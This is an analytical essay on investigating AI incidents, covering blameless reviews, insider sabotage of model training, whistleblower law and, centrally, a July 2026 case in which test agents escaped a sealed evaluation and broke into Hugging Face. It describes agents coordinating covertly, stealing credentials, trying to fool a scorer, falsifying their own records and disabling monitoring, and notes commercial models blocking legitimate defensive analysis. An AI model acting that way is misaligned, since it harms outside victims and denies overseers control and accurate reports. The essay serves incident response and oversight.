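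Reason's complaint about "no blame" also applies to software reviews. If every report describes the person as "an engineer" and ends with a process fix, nobody may notice that the same engineer has bypassed review five times. Companies can partly prevent this by keeping names in a restricted record, but then staff have to trust whoever holds it.

A blameless review can also protect managers. Somebody decided that the release could not wait nine days for a review, and a report that blames "the process" spares that person as well as the engineer. Investigators using Reason's method can address this by asking the same questions about the manager's decision. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist whose version of the scheme comes from a project at the oil company Shell, gives managers and supervisors their own column of duties for every kind of violation. Where a whole team routinely ignores a procedure,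 he prescribes coaching at all levels for having condoned it. This is difficult in practice because managers usually choose who runs the review.

Organisations can also adopt the vocabulary of just culture and go on punishing people as before. ECRI found leaders who could define error and recklessness correctly but whose organisations' personnel policies threatened discipline for vague offences such as "poor behavioral choices".

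### The ByteDance intern

Some insiders do intend harm. Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed it had fired an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models. It then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company said he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. ByteDance said the interference affected a research project but no commercial ones.

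Tian admits interfering but disputes the scale and the motive. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares his account with a document by former colleagues, three of whom signed it.

| | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About ten days | Four months |
| Method | About five manual interventions, with a program that GPT helped him write | Altered code in several parts of the training process |
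| Effect | Disrupted one intern's experiments | Disrupted two projects, one of them a strategic video model |
| Reason | The other intern was stopping people's programs, and managers had not dealt with it | Not established, though the target moved to the project with more resources |

The colleagues say the team spent May to July hunting for a technical fault. When a few machines out of many go wrong intermittently, the cause could be the hardware, data, settings or code, and a run that recovers after a change may have recovered by chance. On 30 July someone happened to notice odd changes to the data-loading code on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and its owner had used the machine, and the next day the team found suspicious code in Tian's personal directory.

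They also say that he had been attending the debugging meetings. If so, an open and trusting review would have told him every week where the team planned to look next. Insider-threat procedure is meant for this situation, and the team resolved it with the kind of evidence the procedure protects, an unaltered login record. Records also mattered afterwards, when Tian at first denied everything, blamed another intern and complained to the police about slander, according to a ByteDance insider's claim reported in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (申妈的朋友圈, 2026).

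A Beijing court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract and rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026. Tian said he had apologised in court and thought the sum was fair.

A just-culture review would also examine how management acted before the sabotage. If Tian is right that the team had complained about the other intern without result, management had already failed, though that doesn't excuse the sabotage. 凤凰网 also concludes that a team sharing code and machines can't rely on mutual trust in place of access limits and audit records.

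In another Chinese case, an algorithm engineer whom the reports call only Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison, in Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model, according to IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026).

### Secrets, leaks and whistleblowers

AI developers also have a great deal to steal. Somebody who copies a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it, and staff can take other valuable material too. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. Prosecutors said he had copied thousands of internal documents into a notes app and uploaded them as PDFs to his own computer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case*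 (2026) reported that in August 2026 the judge let the theft verdicts stand but threw out the espionage verdicts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Even a full investigation and trial may not establish why an employee took material.

Companies therefore have good reason to monitor staff, but monitoring that catches thieves also catches people who talk to journalists or regulators. The software may flag a safety researcher who downloads test results to show the authorities just as it would flag a spy.

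The California Legislature's *SB 53* protects some of these people by barring developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop covered staff from telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a "specific and substantial" danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it, according to the text on FindLaw. Officers and directors receive the disclosures at least quarterly, except those accused in a disclosure, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

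These rules would do little for the engineer or her colleagues. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident, according to Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107*. Bad medical advice to scattered users probably doesn't count. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act protects all employees who report a breach of it, but only those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so people at the outside firms that build and run tests are not covered.

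SB 53 forbids punishing someone for disclosing a danger, whereas the Danish law protects people who report their own mistakes. An engineer who used the anonymous channel to admit to the skipped review would apparently still face discipline for skipping it.

### How one inquiry silences other people

Suppose the company chooses the security procedure. The engineer's account stops working and she is gone from the office. The lawyers have advised silence, so her colleagues hear only that it is "a security matter".

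Two testers had thought for weeks that the model was too eager to agree with people. One had mentioned it in a chat and got no reply. The other had sent a worrying transcript to a friend on another team who wasn't supposed to see it. Neither contributed to the failure, but both now have a reason to keep quiet, and the second has a reason to delete the message. An impression that a model seems wrong, like the one OpenAI's testers had about GPT-4o, usually isn't logged, so investigators learn of it only if somebody volunteers it.

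Staff can stay silent after the case ends, as the fall in Danish reports after 1997 suggests. The Global Aviation Information Network concludes that a single breach of trust can damage a reporting system, and recommends separating the people who collect and analyse reports from those who can impose discipline. At an AI developer, the security team could keep the logs while a safety team that can't discipline anyone interviews the testers, under a written rule that it will pass on only evidence of recklessness or sabotage. The company can also tell staff on the Tuesday that it is looking into a change to a training setting, that skipping the review isn't in itself a firing offence, and whom to call if they noticed anything odd about the model.

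## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, discovered a break-in by a swarm of AI agents. It did not know who was running them, so it had nobody to interview. The agents were OpenAI's and had got out of a test, but OpenAI did not connect them to the break-in until 20 July, a week after it ended.

### One break-in, two companies

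Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a fairly standard security response. The company's monitoring flagged the intrusion earlier that week. Staff closed the flaws the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials and told law enforcement. They also advised users to replace their access tokens.

Hugging Face used AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions and work out what the intruder had done. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a responder studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. It now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

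Hugging Face guessed that the agents ran on either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted downloadable one. In both cases, someone would have intended the attack. The third possibility, that a developer had lost control of a test, was easy to miss because, according to OpenAI, no group of AI agents was previously known to have attacked without authorisation.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off and in an environment meant to be sealed from the internet. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. At Hugging Face they ran their own code on 41 of the production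 workers that process datasets, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on the incident.

| Date (2026) | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI | Agents in training reach the internet, and around this time a team notices some of the activity |
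| 27 June | OpenAI | Responders trace a security alert to an evaluation and let it continue |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI | Responders find an administrator-level compromise, close the holes, revoke credentials and report a flaw to the vendor |
| 7 July | OpenAI | Evaluations resume |
| 8 July | OpenAI | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Agents break in and spread until staff lock them out |
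| 16 July | Hugging Face | The company discloses an intrusion by an unidentified attacker |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | A new alert leads responders to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | Both | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The company announces the link |

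### The warnings before the break-in

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert after detecting scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym agents, which were using the package service to leave each other messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

OpenAI does not explain that advice. One plausible reason is that a security team is usually relieved when an alert turns out to come from the company's own test. The responders had found out who was responsible and that nobody hostile was involved. A safety investigator would have gone on to ask why the agents were doing something nobody had told them to do.

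Responders handled the security side quickly and competently. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the package service. The next day responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that the agents had administrator-level control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. They had a rebuilt service running less than six hours after opening the incident, and on 6 July they reported the flaw to JFrog, the vendor.

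The repair had closed one route to the internet but had not changed what led the agents to look for one. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through other flaws in the same service.

The test was part of the reason. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some are probably impossible. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. When an agent could not solve its task honestly, it kept looking for another way to pass.

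The rest of the problem was in the internal model, which had been trained while the earlier message board and the earlier route to the internet were open. Training had also rewarded it for cheating. For example, one agent copied the hidden program it was supposed to recreate, and the training system scored this as a success. Rebuilding the service erased the old messages but did not change the model, and on 8 July agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt service.

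Several groups at OpenAI each knew part of this. Around 26 May, one team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The on-call staff learned of the messages in June, and the responders in July knew about the administrator access. When the evaluations restarted, the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the message board or did not understand its importance. Agents had also used leaked Hugging Face tokens to create a repository there on 26 May. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in, but aviation investigators would have called it a near miss.

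OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The signals were less clear at the time, since agents probe their surroundings often and the July compromise looked like an internal problem. Nobody could have retrained the model in two days, but responders could have kept ExploitGym switched off, removed the unsolved tasks, or given the agents the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its customers. In preliminary experiments after the incident, this last measure cut attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Those are OpenAI's own figures, but they suggest that an easy precaution was available to anybody who asked about the agents' behaviour.

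### How ordinary traces joined the two inquiries

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation more than five hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems. These agents ran on a different internal model and had got in with material that earlier agents had left behind.

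At that point OpenAI had no reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July its responders searched files from an outside account where the agents had stored material and found Hugging Face credentials. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the intruder it was investigating had taken them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

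The matching credentials, hostname and storage account were conventional indicators of compromise, and they resolved a week-old question within a day. OpenAI could not have learned that the victim was Hugging Face by studying the model's training. The agents had to move through other people's computers to get what they were after, so they left the same evidence a human intruder would.

Investigators usually identify the attacker near the end of a security inquiry, but here that finding raised the question of why a model under test had attacked anyone.

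### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, the evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the message board. But of the 533 that were active on it during the main phase of the attack, over 90% took part.

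Wijk and colleagues also give a different account of the motive. OpenAI said the agents were cheating by looking for the solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found that they mainly wanted to know how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their work and reject any answer they had not obtained legitimately. They broke into Hugging Face to learn how to get past that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not built one, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

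The evidence that the scorer was the main motive is good but not conclusive. The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, and they think the two motives often overlapped, so their disagreement with OpenAI is partly one of emphasis. The disagreement still matters for prevention, because if the scorer was the main motive, locking away the answers would not have removed it.

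The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were doing something they should not. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." One agent refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did. Some restraint came from other agents. One agent that had found a way to email a researcher asked the others whether it should request access to a dataset, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person).

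Some agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 7%, all of them small tests. But OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different sets of records. Either way, investigators of such an incident have to consider that the agents may have altered the evidence.

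### Limits of the outside investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed. The two sides also agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

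OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public version. It allowed only 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not query the internal model behind most of the attack.

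GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it made errors they took some time to notice. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they cannot rule out that it lied. They had little choice about using AI, because many of the transcripts run to several million tokens. If the average were only two million, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each transcript and about 65 working years for all 1,300.

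OpenAI could have used a different model. Hugging Face had shown a few weeks earlier that a downloadable model could analyse the same attack. Running one on OpenAI's machines would have kept the transcripts in-house and avoided asking GPT-5.6 Sol to report on copies of itself. A downloadable model might have analysed the attack less well, however.

The investigators make the most serious criticism of their report themselves, in a footnote. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in next time. Wijk and colleagues write that this affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

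Because of the agreed scope, they studied the agents closely but hardly studied the staff. Other developers could learn most from the decisions to let the evaluation continue on 27 June and to restart on 7 July, but the public has only OpenAI's short account of those decisions.

### Is a misbehaving agent an adversary?

Security teams plan for an opponent who watches, adapts and evades, and the agents did all three. After OpenAI rebuilt the package service, the agents found other flaws in it. They worked around Hugging Face's automatic defences and gave malicious changes harmless-sounding descriptions. They divided up the work, with some agents coordinating others. OpenAI compares their behaviour to coordinated attacks by conventional hackers. Hugging Face assumed it faced an attacker and defended itself successfully, whereas OpenAI failed when it repaired the service as if the agents would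 not look for other flaws. On this view, defenders have to plan for what an agent will do next, whether or not it has intentions in the human sense.

One argument for calling the attack a malfunction is that nobody wanted the agents to carry it out. Training had rewarded them for persisting and getting around obstacles, and the test then gave them obstacles they couldn't pass honestly. Changing their instructions and software apparently made them far less likely to attack, whereas new instructions wouldn't stop a spy. OpenAI could also switch the agents off. Early on 12 July a large share of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked the rest out. The investigators think some outside process ended those runs, but they don't know what it was.

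The two sides disagree most usefully over what the agents were evading. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often thought about getting past automated checks, but usually only when a check blocked their next step. They found very little sign of agents trying to hide from people, and even the clearest cases were weak, such as an agent that considered keeping a method to itself in case wider use led to a fix. The agents also described their deceptions openly in their written reasoning, and OpenAI believes that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This openness makes "opponent" an odd description of these agents. It would fit a model that planned around its human overseers much better, and the next incident may involve a different kind of agent.

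Both labels can also mislead. Calling the agents adversaries can shift attention from the company that built and tested them, much as blaming a rogue employee does. Calling the behaviour a malfunction can suggest that the fault is passive and will stay the same until somebody fixes it. It seems most accurate to describe the incident as a malfunction that behaves like an adversary while it lasts. The developer has to repair the malfunction as carefully as if it were dealing with an adversary.

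On either view, responders cut off access, replace credentials, warn victims and save the evidence. The table lists steps that differ.

| Step | If the agents are an adversary | If it is a malfunction | What the July case supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the test | Responders may watch for a while to find every way in | Stop at once, because watching prolongs the harm | Stop at once, since OpenAI controlled the machines and could study them afterwards |
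| Reading the logs | Compare them with records the agents could not reach | Take them as accurate | Compare them, since some agents falsified theirs |
| Repair | Close the holes and remove whatever the agents left behind | Change the training, the tasks or the instructions | Do both, as OpenAI had done only the first by 7 July |
| Restarting | Wait until no trace of the intruder remains | Wait until tests show that the behaviour has changed | Test the behaviour, because the same model found a new way out within a day |
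| Telling others | Share traces privately and keep detection methods secret | Publish the causes | Publish the causes, but be careful with detection methods |
| Calling the police | Report the crime | Probably pointless, as there is no attacker to catch | The victim should call, because it cannot know which kind it faces |

Deciding what to publish is the hardest of these. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records and find similar break-ins, which is a strong argument for openness. But the agents had based their idea of the scorer on a public paper, and then tried to deceive the scorer they imagined. A future agent with internet access could use a published account of its developer's monitors in the same way. Developers can publish what other companies need to know, which is what went wrong and what in training encouraged it, and withhold the exact signs that trigger an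 alarm.

The choice of label had its largest effect on the decision to restart. OpenAI restarted its evaluations much as it would have after an ordinary break-in, even though the intruder was the model it was about to run again. The company now accepts that such behaviour does not fit neatly into either its safety or its security procedures, and is writing new escalation rules.

### The Senate and California

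Politicians and prosecutors have since taken up the questions that the outside investigators agreed to leave alone. By the end of August, a coalition of state attorneys general was demanding information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly describes the company as having "released" an experimental model, when in fact the agents escaped from an internal test. The error matters because it presents a containment failure as a deliberate choice.

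On 9 September, Republican senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about what he called "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He asked 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, asked about the company's safeguards and operating procedures and wanted a reply by 24 September (TMTPost, *美参议员就Hugging Face事件质询OpenAI*).

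California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had begun investigating after the attack (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and argues that its conduct is a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state is also seeking civil penalties.

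California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the story of an AI gone "rogue". It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks. He also writes that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

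OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic's incidents support his first point. But if every lab knows that agents misbehave in tests, it becomes harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in.

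The timeline supports part of the state's claim. The exact attack would have been hard to predict, because before July nobody had publicly described hundreds of agents organising an attack on an outside company, and the agents used flaws that the vendor had not known about. But by 6 July OpenAI had evidence that its agents had taken control of one of its services during an evaluation, so it was reasonable to expect the same agents to try something similar on the same tasks.

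Accounts also differ over how OpenAI found out. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says that its own systems raised an alert on 19 July and that it called Hugging Face the next day. Both accounts could be partly true, since the alert concerned OpenAI's systems and the link to Hugging Face became clear only when the companies compared evidence.

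The lawsuit could make developers less willing to publish accounts of their own failures. Bonta uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, including its report that some internal agents were able to disable monitoring. AI has no equivalent of aviation's protected investigation records, so a company that describes its mistakes in detail also helps anyone who sues it. But the attorney general can demand documents and testimony, while METR and Redwood Research had to work with what OpenAI agreed to provide. If the case proceeds, people outside OpenAI may learn for the first time who decided to let the evaluation continue and what they knew when they did.

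## Switching between the two kinds of inquiry, and running both

OpenAI restarted its tests in July 2026 after a security repair, although the larger problem was how its model behaved. To avoid that kind of mistake, an organisation has to decide in advance who leads while the cause is unknown, and what would cause someone else to take over. American aviation has had a rule for this since 2000.

### The aviation rule

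The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and usually has priority over every other federal agency. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, it must give up that priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, in consultation with the NTSB's chair, determines that circumstances reasonably indicate that a crash "may have been caused by an intentional criminal act". The NTSB can still continue its own investigation.

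A weaker suspicion is enough to protect evidence. If a federal law enforcement agency suspects a crime and notifies the NTSB, the NTSB keeps the lead but must work with that agency to preserve any evidence of the crime.

Congress also made sure that the NTSB's role would not depend on whether the event was accidental. The bill's text in the Congressional Record (2000) defines an accident as including damage to vehicles "regardless of whether the initiating event is accidental or otherwise". Senators were partly trying to protect safety investigators from prosecutors. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments* (2000), they complained that criminal inquiries had impeded the NTSB's work on the crashes of a ValuJet airliner and a Fine Air cargo plane. In some investigations, court orders had stopped the NTSB from testing critical parts.

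### TWA Flight 800

On 17 July 1996 a TWA Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island soon after leaving New York for Paris, killing all 230 people aboard. Investigators considered three explanations: a bomb, a missile or a mechanical failure. The FBI put more than 500 agents on the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Ends Probe of TWA Flight 800 Crash*. A former insider recalls in AIN's *TWA 800... 10 years later* (2006) that who would lead the investigation depended on whether the site was a crime scene or an accident scene, which nobody yet knew.

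The law already gave the NTSB priority in the TWA Flight 800 investigation, but the FBI ran it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800* (2000) records NTSB staff's testimony to senators. Michael Marx, a former NTSB metallurgist, testified that by the autumn of 1996 investigators had most of the wreckage and saw no bomb or missile damage, so it was unreasonable to keep pushing those theories. The FBI still controlled the hangar, where it banned cameras, had its own photographer take the pictures, and did not let prints leave the building.

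In January 1997 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which has long experience with explosions, concluded in a report that a mechanical failure had destroyed the plane. Senator Charles Grassley accused the FBI of keeping the report from the NTSB. The FBI said it had sent the report, but his subcommittee found only an unsigned draft of the covering letter, and the NTSB had no record of receiving it. The FBI closed its inquiry that November. In August 2000 the NTSB blamed an explosion of vapour in the centre fuel tank. It could not be certain what had ignited the vapour, but thought a short circuit outside the tank was the most likely source (Flight Safety Foundation, 2001).

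The FBI had good reason to suspect a bomb at first. A trial over a plot to destroy American airliners was under way, and a bomb went off at the Atlanta Olympics ten days after the crash. NTSB investigators later defended the joint inquiry as thorough and its conclusion as correct, according to Flying's *NTSB Rejects TWA Flight 800 Missile Claim*.

The rule Congress passed in 2000 would have settled some of this by letting the Attorney General openly give the FBI the lead in July 1996 and giving the NTSB a clear right to carry on. But the rule has no procedure for handing the lead back, so it would not have made the FBI give up priority when the wreckage stopped supporting the bomb theory. The Attorney General, who decides whether the FBI takes the lead, also oversees the FBI.

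The rule also would not have guaranteed that the ATF report reached the NTSB. Agencies had been legally required since 1975 to exchange information about an accident promptly. Training together may help more. In August 2005 the NTSB ran a five-day course with the FBI's evidence teams, including a session on "Accident vs. crime".

### OpenAI's thirty minutes

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published a plan that focuses on when to stop. Automated monitors read its models' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to end an evaluation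 automatically if nobody responds.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to OpenAI's own test and let the test run. Under the new rule, an alert is not false just because responders know who set it off, and in this case the agents really were scanning the network.

The same deadlines would have helped on 19 July, when responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the evaluation after an alert at 12:03 UTC. With thirty minutes to notify people and thirty to decide, they would have paused it by about 13:03, before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43. But OpenAI describes the deadlines as part of its system for monitoring models' reasoning, and both of these alerts came from conventional security tools, so the deadlines will have to cover those tools as well.

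OpenAI is also writing a protocol for misaligned behaviour. Its severity triggers will cover attempts to get round boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attempts to defeat another company's security controls. The protocol will specify which teams must take part and who decides whether to pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders or restart. OpenAI had not named those teams or decision-makers when it announced the plan, which has no equivalent of the aviation handover. The restart decision matters most because the company got it wrong on 7 July.

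### Proposals from outside the companies

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving a government agency a central role. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency would coordinate emergency containment where needed and look for root causes once the immediate threat was over. It could then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

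A developer could apply this test on the first day without knowing the cause. If it had claimed that its model could not help amateurs attack a power grid, it would have to report evidence that the model had helped one do this, whether the amateur used a jailbreak or just asked. As Ortega acknowledges, developers would have an incentive to claim as little as possible, so the agency might have to review the documents. The proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed OpenAI's internal test.

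*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts and leaders in industry and government, who ranked incident response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among ways to improve AI security. The paper finds that existing frameworks largely don't cover misalignment incidents, and it calls for clear authority to take disruptive steps, planned handoffs between developers and the companies that use their models, and practice exercises. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and supplied the test environment in Anthropic's incidents, so they have both relevant experience and a commercial interest.

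A playbook would also have to join the kinds of incident that NIST plans to handle in separate workstreams.

### A combined procedure

The table sets out one way to do this. Asterisks mark entries that are the author's synthesis of several cases, not established practice.

| | Attack | Malfunction | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Map an intruder's access, then remove all of it together; close abusive accounts at once | Switch off the feature or restore an earlier version at once | Switch off the harmful feature within an hour, and lock the model away without deleting it* |
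| Evidence | Logs, copies of disks and traces of the attacker, fit for use in court | Model version, instructions, training records and test results | Both sets, copied before any repair and open to both teams* |
| Who hears about it | Lawyers, police and other likely targets | Affected users, staff and other developers | Affected users, known victims, and one named person from each team who sees everything* |
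| Staff interviews | After copying the logs, and without warning colleagues only if the traces point to an employee* | On the first day, by people who cannot discipline anyone | On the first day, after copying the logs* |
| Publication | Advice to users at once, details of the flaw after the repair; hold back detection methods | The cause, in enough detail for others to check their own systems | Within days, what happened and what is still unknown, with a date for the next statement* |

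The advice on removing an intruder comes from CISA, and the advice on closing accounts comes from Anthropic's response to the 2025 espionage campaign. A malfunction needs no waiting period. OpenAI, for example, restored the old GPT-4o before it knew which change had caused the flattery. When the cause is unknown, the two approaches conflict less than they seem to. A sudden shutdown might warn an intruder, but an intruder learns fairly little when a company switches off a broken feature, because the company would do that whatever had broken it. The security team can also keep watching the network. After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped running the model behind most of the attack and moved the model's files to restricted storage, which ended the danger without destroying evidence.

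Giving both teams access to the evidence avoids a problem from the TWA 800 investigation, where the NTSB's metallurgists could not take their own photographs because another agency controlled the hangar. Naming a person from each team guards against what happened at OpenAI, where several groups each knew part of the story before the break-in.

The entries on interviews follow from the case of the engineer who skipped a review. Aviation has had similar trouble. The senators who wrote the 2000 bill noted that NTSB investigators had been unable to interview transport operators as litigation increased. One set of interviews can sometimes serve both teams. In the TWA 800 investigation, the NTSB's witness group worked from the FBI's documents. But investigators who rely on another team's interviews are limited by the questions that team didn't ask. At a company, the safety interviewer should go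 first, or staff will treat every interview as a security interview.

Publishing a notice before the cause is known can be useful. Hugging Face did so on 16 July, and its notice led OpenAI to get in touch the next day.

The procedure also needs a rule for deciding which inquiry has priority. One answer, also a synthesis, is to appoint a security lead and a safety lead in advance, with one executive above them who decides. The executive can use a threshold like the one in the retailer's refund case, where even a fairly small chance of an attack justified a security response. Every 48 hours, the lead with priority must show what evidence still supports it, or priority goes back to the other lead. The aviation rule lacks this step. The other inquiry continues throughout.

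### A wrong dose

Suppose a pharmacy chain has an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines from leaflets in the company's files. On Monday at 9:00 a pharmacist reports that the assistant told a parent to give a child 20 ml of fever medicine in one dose. The correct dose is 5 ml, up to four times a day. The company had installed a new version of the model on Friday, so everyone suspects the update, and the safety lead takes charge.

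By 9:40 the assistant no longer answers questions about doses, but it still books collections. Engineers copy the model version, the leaflets and the access records. They find in the logs that 31 customers have asked about doses since Friday, and pharmacists phone all of them.

That afternoon the engineers run the old version of the model on a copy of the system, and it gives the same wrong dose. The leaflet was changed late on Friday night, through the account of a pharmacist who is abroad on holiday. This now looks like an attack, so the executive gives the security lead priority. Her team resets the account's password and checks for other altered leaflets. On Tuesday the company tells the public, without mentioning a hacker, that a leaflet changed, that it does not yet know how, and that it will say more on Thursday.

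The safety inquiry continues, and its interviewer asks branch staff how leaflets normally get updated. One says a program imports them from a supplier every Friday, using the absent pharmacist's account because nobody set up a separate one. Access records show that Friday's login came from the company's own server. The supplier had added a column for the total daily dose, and the program had copied that number into the space for a single dose. At Wednesday's review the security lead has no evidence of an intruder, and priority returns to the safety lead.

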